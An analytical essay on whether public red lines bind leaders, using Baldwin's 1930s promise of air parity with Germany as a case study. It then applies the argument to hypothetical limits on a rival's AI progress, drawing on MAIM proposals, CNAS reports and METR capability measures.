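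Someone outside the government can also announce that the line has been crossed. An opposition party has a strong incentive to do so, and journalists may have their own sources. But they need evidence, and voters may discount an accusation from the president's opponents. An independent inspector would be more convincing, but usually needs the rival's permission to enter, which Syria refused the United Nations for months.

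Both remedies, a precise definition and a trusted count, may be necessary. Suppose the president had published an exact definition of the missiles she meant, which raises the chance that voters see a broken promise rather than a technicality from 50 to 90 percent. The overall chance of a perceived default rises to 54 percent and the expected penalty to 27, still less than the 40 she would lose by bombing, so she does nothing. If instead an inspector whom everyone believes announces the count, but the definition is as loose as before, the expected penalty is 25, and again she does nothing. With both the inspector and the definition, the expected penalty is 45, and she bombs.

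Voters may also come to object to the repeated redefinition itself. Many will give the president the benefit of the doubt the first time she restates her line, but by the third time her opponents can read out all the versions in order. If the chance of a perceived default is 0.3 after the first restatement, 0.5 after the second and 0.7 after the third, the cost of restating rises from 20 to 30 and then to 40. Leaving aside the growth of the arsenal, she then has no reason to prefer a third restatement to bombing. Such a rise is plausible, but the survey experiments on empty threats mostly describe a single crisis and don't estimate how quickly voters lose patience. Long gaps between restatements would help her, because fewer voters would remember the earlier versions.

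A leader can also make the promise easier to keep by threatening less. If closing Velia's ports to Dorran's ships costs 12 and gains 4, the net cost is 8, so even an expected penalty of 15 is enough to make the president do it. Gradual pressure also suits a gradual offence, as in Schelling's example of the French troops who occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 and warned that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman cut off the supplies they completely depended on, and they left. But a rival may be willing to put up with a small response, and voters may care less about a small promise.

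### Britain's promise to match its rivals in the air

Britain in the 1930s offers a test of a public promise about a rival's growing forces. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have military aircraft, but by 1934 Germany was plainly building them. Stanley Baldwin was then the Conservative leader and the second figure in Ramsay MacDonald's coalition government. On March 8, 1934, in the annual House of Commons debate on the air force budget, he promised that Britain would no longer be "in a position inferior to any country within striking distance" in the air. Winston Churchill, then a Conservative outside the government, read the words back to the House a year later, in a speech the International Churchill Society has published as *May 2, 1935*.

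Baldwin's promise was not a red line, because he had promised to match a rival, not to attack one. Keeping it required money and factories rather than a war, and a government that fell behind could still catch up. By the decision rule, the public should find it easier to hold a leader to such a promise than to a threat of bombing. But like a limit on Dorran's missiles, the promise depended on a quantity that a rival controlled and that few people in Britain could count.

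The promise was vague from the start. It set no date, and Britain was already well behind France. Britain had about 420 first-line aircraft, meaning those in service with fighting squadrons, while France had 1,210 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, January 31, 1934). In April a member asked whether the government would now build up to a "one-Power standard", and MacDonald replied that he could add nothing to what Baldwin had said (Hansard, April 9, 1934). In May the air minister's deputy, Philip Sassoon, would not say whether an air force 1,300 miles from London counted as within striking distance when another member asked him (Hansard, May 2, 1934).

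On November 28, 1934, Churchill tried to make the government confirm or deny his claims about German air strength. According to Hansard, he sent Baldwin his main points in advance and told the House to treat as true anything that Baldwin did not contradict. He then said that Germany's air force was rapidly approaching equality with Britain's, would be at least as strong within a year, and would be nearly 50 percent stronger by the end of 1936. These comparisons excluded the German mail and passenger planes that mechanics could convert into bombers in a few hours. He estimated that there were already 200 to 300 of these.

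Baldwin replied that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft. He warned the House not to compare these figures with the British ones, because they included training and reserve machines, while Britain's 880 were all first-line. This was a fair point, but it meant that nobody outside the government could check the comparison. He said Germany's real strength was less than half of Britain's in Europe, and that in a year Britain would still be ahead by nearly 50 percent. He also thought the danger from converted airliners was exaggerated.

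He also renewed the promise, saying that the government was determined "in no conditions to accept any position of inferiority" to a future German air force. This was narrower than his March promise of equality with every country in range, which included France, but few people in Britain feared a French attack and most listeners had probably had Germany in mind all along.

The reply worked. Churchill later recalled that the former prime minister David Lloyd George had said he was completely reassured, and that the Liberal leader, Herbert Samuel, had accepted the government's figures over Churchill's. Churchill was eloquent and had his own sources, but the government overcame his warning that the promise was in danger by claiming to have better information.

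### Hitler's figures and Baldwin's admission

Hitler changed this in March 1935, when he told the British foreign secretary, John Simon, that Germany had reached parity with Britain in the air. German officials then gave a figure of 800 to 850 first-line aircraft. About two weeks earlier, Sassoon had told the Commons that Britain was still substantially ahead.

Whether Britain had fallen behind depended on what one counted:

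| British aircraft counted | Number | Compared with Germany's 800 to 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular first-line aircraft at home and overseas, November 1934 | 880 | Slightly ahead |
| Aircraft in Britain, including auxiliary and reserve squadrons, November 1934 | Just under 690 | Behind |
| First-line aircraft based at home, without the fleet's, May 1935 | 580 | Well behind |

The first two figures were six months old when the last one appeared, but new squadrons were forming slowly, so the differences come mostly from how each count was made. A government determined to deny that it had broken its promise could have cited the figures in the top row.

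MacDonald at first tried to keep both the promise and the ambiguity. On May 2, 1935, he told the House that Baldwin's declaration stood. Churchill answered, "It stands only as a declaration." A few days later Earl Winterton, another Conservative critic, asked for a table of British and German first-line strength, including the age of the designs, so that members could study it before the next debate. Hansard for May 7 records MacDonald's reply that he was anxious to share all the available information but could not conveniently do so in that form.

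Baldwin gave way on May 22, 1935. According to Hansard, he maintained that his November figure for German aircraft had been right but said that his estimate of the future had been "completely wrong". Neither he nor his advisers had known how fast German production was speeding up. He said that even now his only facts came from Hitler. He announced that Britain would aim for about 1,500 first-line aircraft, by March 1937 according to TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* (1935). The government would form about 71 new squadrons in 1935 and 1936, instead of 22.

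Baldwin had admitted to a bad forecast, which is not quite the same as admitting to a broken promise. In the terms used for Obama's exits, he offered the excuse that he had lacked information, and he put off fulfilment for about two years. He also left himself room to restate the promise later. "It is always difficult to know what parity is," he told the House, and he conceded that the figure of 1,500 involved some guesswork. He based it on the size of the French air force, which Hitler had said he meant to match. The French total was itself uncertain, although France did not hide its air force as Germany did. The Commons had heard a figure of 1,210 the year before, Baldwin now used about 1,500 after leaving out aircraft in the Far East, and TIME put it at 1,700.

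According to Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935), the Liberal Archibald Sinclair asked whether parity included Germany's convertible airliners, Britain's naval aircraft and auxiliary squadrons, and each country's reserves and capacity to build more. He suspected that the government might later stretch the formula to justify larger increases. A loosely defined quantity gives a leader this freedom, which Baldwin could have used to do more than he had promised as easily as to do less.

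### Why Baldwin escaped punishment

Baldwin's critics now had the text of his promise, a figure from the rival and Baldwin's own admission. This was everything the theory of audience costs requires of them, but very little followed. Churchill said nothing had surprised him more than the "coolness" with which the House took the news, and Winterton thought earlier parliaments would have been in an uproar. Churchill also said the confession did Baldwin "the greatest credit", though he wanted an inquiry into how the intelligence had failed to reach ministers. Papers Past's *British Decision*, a New Zealand newspaper report of the debate, ran under the heading "No need for panic", but its text came from a British official news service.

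The vote at the end of the debate shows part of the reason. Labour moved a token cut in the budget, and the government won by 340 votes to 52. Labour did not want the government to keep its promise of parity. Clement Attlee told the House that Britain should seek disarmament through the League of Nations instead of building more aircraft. The members most upset about the broken promise wanted a bigger air force, and they approved of Baldwin's new offer to build one. Churchill voted with the government.

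Public opinion seems to have divided in a similar way. In the November debate a Labour speaker cited early returns from the Peace Ballot, an unofficial national poll, which showed overwhelming support for reducing armaments by international agreement. Churchill had been told that the government held back because the public was not ready for rearmament, though he thought voters would have responded to a frank warning. If the government was right about the public, keeping its promise early could have hurt it as much as breaking it.

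Baldwin became prime minister in June 1935, two weeks after his admission. Lord Londonderry lost the Air Ministry in the same reshuffle, so a subordinate may have taken some of the blame. On November 14 Baldwin's coalition won a general election with a majority of more than 200 seats. It lost about a hundred seats to Labour, but Labour had voted against the new aircraft, so those losses are not evidence of anger over air parity. Voters who wanted to punish Baldwin for letting Germany catch up had no major party to vote for instead.

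The election is therefore weak evidence that voters forgave a broken promise, because it gave them little chance to punish one. The debates are better evidence of how such a promise loses its force. For a year the government could answer every challenge with figures that nobody else could check. The breach became plain only because Hitler wanted the world to know how strong he was, whereas a rival hiding a forbidden programme would have kept quiet. Even then the critics could not say exactly how large the breach was. Churchill predicted that Germany would be three or four times as strong as Britain by the end of 1935, which his editor notes was too gloomy.

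The promise had some effect, because Churchill could quote it and ministers had to keep explaining how their plans fitted it. But a government that saw a hostile air force growing within reach of London would have built more aircraft anyway, and Baldwin defended the programme mainly as something any responsible government had to do. The promise probably influenced the size of the programme more than the decision to expand. Baldwin chose 1,500 aircraft because that was roughly what France had and what Germany said it wanted. Attlee and Sinclair both objected that matching Germany's numbers would not protect London from bombing.

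## Would a public limit on a rival's AI progress bind the leader who declared it?

A government that wanted to limit a rival's artificial intelligence would have to judge what software inside the rival's data centres can do, which is harder than counting physical objects like the German aircraft Baldwin and his critics argued over. The idea of enforcing such a limit by force goes back at least to 2023, when, according to MIRI, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI and said its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Since 2025 researchers and former officials have made more detailed proposals. As of early December 2026, however, no head of government appears to have publicly threatened force against a rival whose AI passes a stated level, so any judgement about whether such a threat would bind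 a leader has to draw on threats about other things.

### What strategists have proposed

The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed it in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that alone had such AI could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks to open ones, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

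Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on acting first. A state disrupts its rival's project once it sees the project as an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. This differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off that MAIM's name echoes, in which each side can destroy the other in reply to an attack.

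They suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development. AI now assists human researchers. In a recursion, many AI systems would design the next generation by themselves, and progress might become very fast. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's view that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

MAIM does not require a public promise. Fear of domination is supposed to be the motive, and a government could watch for a recursion and sabotage it without ever mentioning a limit to its own voters. A president who announced the limit on television would be adding a public commitment to the scheme.

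The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published two relevant reports in 2026. *Red Lines*, published in June, argues for judging Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far it trails American AI. Its six recommendations concern testing, security alerts, public reporting and meetings with allies, and the report contains no threat of force.

The August report, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), is closer to a plan for enforcement. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. He recommends that Washington track "key performance thresholds" for leading AI systems and hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. His recommendations do not include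 public threats, and a threshold that officials track in private creates no audience cost.

Newspapers focused more on what form intervention might take. According to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), Stokes wanted the government to examine options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to strikes on Chinese data centres. At an online event on September 3, he said agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes reckless and warned they could start a war between two nuclear powers.

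The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, published a reply on the news site ifeng, *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). He argued that China should treat an American attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should first strike American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and then targets in the United States itself, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu said he was writing as a private citizen, and noted that neither country's officials discuss such showdowns publicly.

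Hu's threat has the form of a red line, and it is clearer than any limit on AI because everyone would know within hours whether a missile had hit a Chinese data centre. If China's government adopted his position, its promise to retaliate would be much harder to redefine than an American president's promise to stop AGI. The American president would know this when deciding whether to strike.

### What the 2026 talks produced

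Meanwhile, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a separate channel for handling AI incidents. The Associated Press story *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

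None of these reported agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become, and none includes a threat. But the September announcements show how ambiguous the vocabulary is. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, in which the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI and the White House announced one on "Super Intelligence". Trump had proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general because he disliked the old one, but researchers use the word for machines far beyond human ability. If a president promised that China would never have superintelligence, one listener could think China already had it and another could think it was decades away.

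### The dispute over where the line would be

In an essay, MIRI tests MAIM against several conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the state that drew the line must be able to explain in advance what counts as crossing it and to see when that happens.

MIRI doubts that a line at fully automated research meets these conditions. AI already speeds up research, and the speed-up grows as models improve, so a rival can approach full automation by salami tactics. MIRI adds difficulties particular to AI. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it meant to. Developers can improve a finished model considerably with better tools and further training. They cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and foreign spies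 would know less than they do.

Full automation also comes very late. MIRI points out that a model that writes software by itself, which governments would tolerate, may be only a short step from one that gives its owner a decisive advantage. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might last only days or weeks, too short a time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years. If the time is too short, they say, states could use the inspections that MAIM recommends to agree on earlier limits.

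But a government would first have to obtain the inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state could not detect the breach it was threatening to punish until the threat had already secured inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer more generally that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also work despite vague words such as "reasonable". States could start with an ambiguous limit and clarify it through talks, and if talks failed, an early act of minor sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, such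 as "AGI", are too vague even for this. CNAS built its August report around that term.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reaches a similar position from the sceptical side in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He argues that no discrete threshold marks the arrival of superintelligence and that what matters is the gap between the two countries. A week's lead would not give either of them supremacy. He calls self-improving AI a "quite fuzzy and continuous" red line, but he thinks an ambiguous red line can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

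The power grid is weak evidence, because a rival may have left it alone for many other reasons. The drone comparison is more persuasive. But both concern deterring a rival and do little to show that a leader would be bound. A vague threat can frighten China because China does not know what the president will do. The same vagueness leaves the president free to choose, and respondents in survey experiments punish leaders less for dropping vague threats than clear ones. Hendrycks and Khoja may therefore be right that MAIM can work with ambiguous limits, but it would then work for reasons other than audience costs.

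MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, so satellites should be able to find them. The opposition in Congress could check compliance with a limit on a data centre's electrical power. However, limits that are easier to observe tend to be further from the danger. A large data centre is an ordinary commercial building, and few voters would see why it was worth a war.

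### A line at 100 hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that looks suitable for setting a numerical limit. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's mostly software tasks, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

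Suppose a president declares that the United States will act against any Chinese model with a time horizon above 100 hours. Nobody has adopted this line, and it serves here only to show the arithmetic. Going from 27 hours to 100 takes 1.9 doublings, or about 7 months at METR's pace. That is for the best public models anywhere, and Chinese ones would probably follow some months later. If the true horizon in November 2026 was twice the measured one, or half of it, the date moves by one doubling time:

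| True horizon in November 2026 | Doublings needed to reach 100 hours | Months needed | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours | 0.9 | 3.2 | Late February 2027 |
| 27 hours | 1.9 | 6.8 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 13.5 hours | 2.9 | 10.4 | Early October 2027 |

Because the estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, experts could honestly disagree for about seven months about whether a model had crossed the limit. On the day the best estimate reached the limit of 100 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 200. The president could say that she would wait until even the lowest estimate had passed the limit, which would give her another 3.6 months.

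A president could also keep the same limit but change how it is measured, as Churchill feared with the 35 percent limit on the German navy. METR's figure is the length of tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time. Suppose a model can only manage tasks a fifth as long when it has to succeed 80 percent of the time. If the president then said she had always meant 80 percent, the rival would reach her limit 2.3 doublings of task length later, or about 8 months.

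Rapid progress also makes the limit harder to evade. An excuse that in effect doubles the limit delays the next crossing by only 3.6 months. To avoid acting for two years after the first crossing, she would have to raise the limit about a hundredfold, to some 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work for one person. Even voters who could not follow an argument about success rates would notice that increase. When a forbidden quantity grows slowly, as Germany's air force did by comparison, one restatement can last for most of a leader's time in office. With AI, a leader might need several restatements a year, and her critics could quote them together.

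METR's title suggests another way the president could avoid being bound by the limit. A skilled person needs two and a half working weeks for a 100-hour task, so longer tests take longer to prepare and check. The president might not have to redefine the limit if testers could no longer tell with confidence whether a model had crossed it.

### How a president could trap herself

Suppose a future American president says on television that the United States will destroy any Chinese data centre that carries out fully automated AI research. A year later, a Chinese company announces that AI systems now do all the research for its next model. The president's election opponent shows the clip in campaign advertisements, and commentators describe the Chinese project as a threat to the nation's survival. The president might then bomb a data centre that she would have left alone if she had not made the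 threat.

A public limit could bind a leader only if she made a clear threat, which leaders usually avoid. The proposals do not encourage one, since Hendrycks and Khoja recommend ambiguity and Stokes wants thresholds for officials to track. She might still make one by mistake. In September 1962 Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba partly because he did not expect it to do so. A president who believed that China was years from automated research could likewise think that a promise to stop it would please voters and never have to be kept. CNAS warned in June that thinking of AI as a race leads to complacency whenever the American lead grows.

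The public would also have to know that the rival had crossed the limit. In the story the company reveals this itself, much as Hitler revealed the size of his air force. Chinese companies also release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and test them, which outsiders could not do with German bombers. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, which would give the opposition an official measure to quote. By June 2026, however, the department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months late. A more serious obstacle is that the most dangerous project would probably be unreleased. Automated research would take place inside a laboratory, and its owner would have good reason not to release a successful version.

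Her opponents would have to demand that she keep the promise. Some hawks would, and the surveys suggest that hawks are most offended by a retreat. But not all China hawks want to bomb its data centres. Many would rather the United States build better AI faster, or copy what China has built, which *Superpowers and AGI* also recommends. Baldwin escaped in 1935 partly because the main opposition party did not want him to keep his promise. An American president could likewise escape if her critics attacked her for falling behind in the race and said little about the broken threat.

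The argument that a public limit would bind the leader rests mostly on the belief that national survival is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, and a voter who believed that would be unlikely to accept a weaker response than the one promised. CNAS considers the danger overstated, because a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. A second objection is that a president who believes her country is about to lose its independence will consider a strike whether or not she promised one. Her promise affects the decision only if the danger is serious enough for her to consider a strike but not serious enough to justify one by itself.

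Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States had a monopoly on superintelligence. If it did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would attack American AI projects severely enough to delay them by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would give way after such an attack. The chance of all three happening is then about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but none of them depends on anyone keeping a public promise.

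### Why she would more probably redefine the limit

The same president could more easily respond to the Chinese company's announcement by saying that its managers still choose the research goals and approve the budget, so the research is not fully automated. Some experts would agree with her. No treaty or law defines "fully automated" research, and the White House and Beijing did not use the same name for their dialogue. She could rule out this argument by choosing an exact test in advance and naming an independent body to run it. That would remove much of her freedom later, which is a good reason to expect she wouldn't.

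She would also hold most of the evidence. If the company denied the reports, her intelligence agencies would decide how much confidence to express, as agencies did over sarin in Syria. This advantage would be temporary, because officials leak, engineers change jobs and talk, and a senator with good sources can publicise rumours before the government is ready, as Kenneth Keating did over Cuba. But an outsider who accused her of ignoring a breach would be making a technical claim about a foreign laboratory, and she could answer that the full evidence was secret.

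AI progress might not stay gradual enough for the president to redefine her limit. AI could produce a shock as sudden as the attack on Ghouta, which left Obama little room to redefine his line. If a Chinese system shut down hospitals in several American cities, the public would not care how she had defined automation. Delaney thinks a sudden jump in ability would be surprising because the trend has been so steady, but a steady trend can still lead to a sudden disaster. After such a disaster, however, she would be responding to the attack, as most presidents would even if they had never declared a limit on AI.

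China's nuclear weapons make enforcement unlikely, more so than any dispute about definitions. The risk of nuclear war far outweighs the approval a leader would lose by backing down. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney expects the same fear of nuclear war to keep China from striking American soil. Stokes himself acknowledges that strikes could lead to general war.

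The best reply comes from Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. If a rival might soon be able to neutralise a state's nuclear weapons, waiting could be more dangerous than acting. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could do this, because command systems can run without outside connections and even a very good attack might leave dozens of warheads. As long as leaders share that doubt, an audience cost alone is unlikely to make them bomb a nuclear power.

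Attacks on data centres are no longer unthinkable. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and the American-owned sites were outside US territory. An unprovoked strike on data centres in mainland China would be a far greater step.

The president could also choose a milder response, such as tightening export controls on chips, imposing sanctions on the company, or expelling its engineers, and say that she had acted. Any of these would arguably fulfil her threat if she had warned only of grave consequences. But if she had promised to destroy the data centre, they would be substitutes for what she had promised, and China might doubt her resolve.

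Public opinion would probably let the leader choose the milder response. An AP-NORC poll of Americans published in October 2026 was headed *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That worry could lead people to support stopping a rival, but it could equally lead them to want slower progress at home. Americans do not appear to have been asked in any published poll whether they would support bombing Chinese data centres. Delaney believes they care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining supremacy through AI. Only a minority supported strikes even on weaker opponents, in polls about Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2019.

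However, Americans in the 2023 survey experiment rated a president who threatened force and used it above one who stayed out. But the president in that scenario was resisting an invasion, and respondents did not have to consider retaliatory missile strikes on California. A president could reasonably expect voters to resent a war with China much more than a broken promise.

Her options therefore resemble those of the Velian president whose rival passed 100 missiles, except that enforcement is far more dangerous and the count is less certain. A public limit might push her to take a visible step, such as imposing sanctions she would otherwise have put off. It would be much less likely to make her order a strike she did not already want.

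### Enforcing a limit in secret

Most versions of MAIM begin with covert action, which is less dangerous. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Delaney's list of possible sabotage includes paying local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it.

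Audience costs work differently, because voters have to know what happened. With covert enforcement they may see neither the breach nor the response, and what they conclude depends on which of the two comes to light:

| | Voters see a response | Voters see no response |
|---|---|---|
| **Voters know that China crossed the line** | The president kept her word | She seems to have broken it, even if she ordered secret sabotage |
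| **Voters don't know** | She seems to have attacked without cause | They have nothing to judge |

A president who secretly sabotages a Chinese training run gets no credit for keeping her promise. If the public knows that China crossed the limit, it may even punish her for inaction even though she is acting. She would then want to reveal the operation, but that could force China's leaders to retaliate. Secrecy also helps a president who has done nothing, because she can decline to discuss intelligence matters and let people assume she is acting covertly, and her critics cannot prove otherwise.

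Officials could brief senior members of Congress, who might punish a president for doing nothing by blocking her bills or leaking the story. Their disapproval would be a kind of audience cost, but only from a dozen people who are used to keeping secrets. Operations of this kind also eventually become public. The world learned of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, within a few years of its release. By then a leader may have left office, and the rival will certainly have had time to rebuild.

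Covert action may also fail to do what the promise required. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version. In the war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and progress slowed on both sides but never stopped. If a president had promised that China would not cross the line, repeated sabotage might let her put off admitting that it had. That would suit her politically, because she could keep postponing the choice between a strike and a retreat, and few voters would know.

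### China's public and its ruling party

A public American limit would also have a Chinese audience. China's leaders might be willing to slow a project in exchange for similar American restraint, but they would find this harder after an American president had threatened to bomb them, since Chinese survey respondents gave their leaders no credit for retreating under such threats. Nationalist commentators would probably argue, as Hu did in his article, that a firm response was needed to make American hardliners afraid even to consider a strike. A leader who halted a programme under threat would seem to be encouraging those hardliners.

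A private warning would make it easier for China's leaders to comply. Delaney mentions that a government that gives in to sabotage could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. He has the United States in mind, but Beijing could give the same explanation if Washington had not already made its demand public. The incident channel agreed in September could carry such warnings. Using it would give up the supposed advantage of tying the president's hands, but the loss would be small because she could so easily redefine the limit.

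China might also be the country that declares the limit. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and that China carries out the sabotage, but he notes that the roles could be reversed. He adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that Americans could mistake a serious one for another bluff. China's leaders could drop a vague warning about American AI with little backlash at home, since their citizens tend to approve of bluster.

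The Chinese public may not care much. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it guides Silicon Valley. Delaney adds that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Taiwan and the islands in the East China Sea have a place in national history that a foreign company's research programme lacks. People who do not think the danger is real are unlikely to protest because a leader failed to stop it.

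Senior Chinese party figures may see the intelligence on American laboratories and know whether a secret operation took place. Covert enforcement would therefore be less hidden from them than from American voters, and a Chinese leader who had promised his colleagues to act could face a real penalty for doing nothing. But Washington would find it very hard to observe either the promise or the penalty. Such a promise might push China's leader towards sabotage without deterring the United States.
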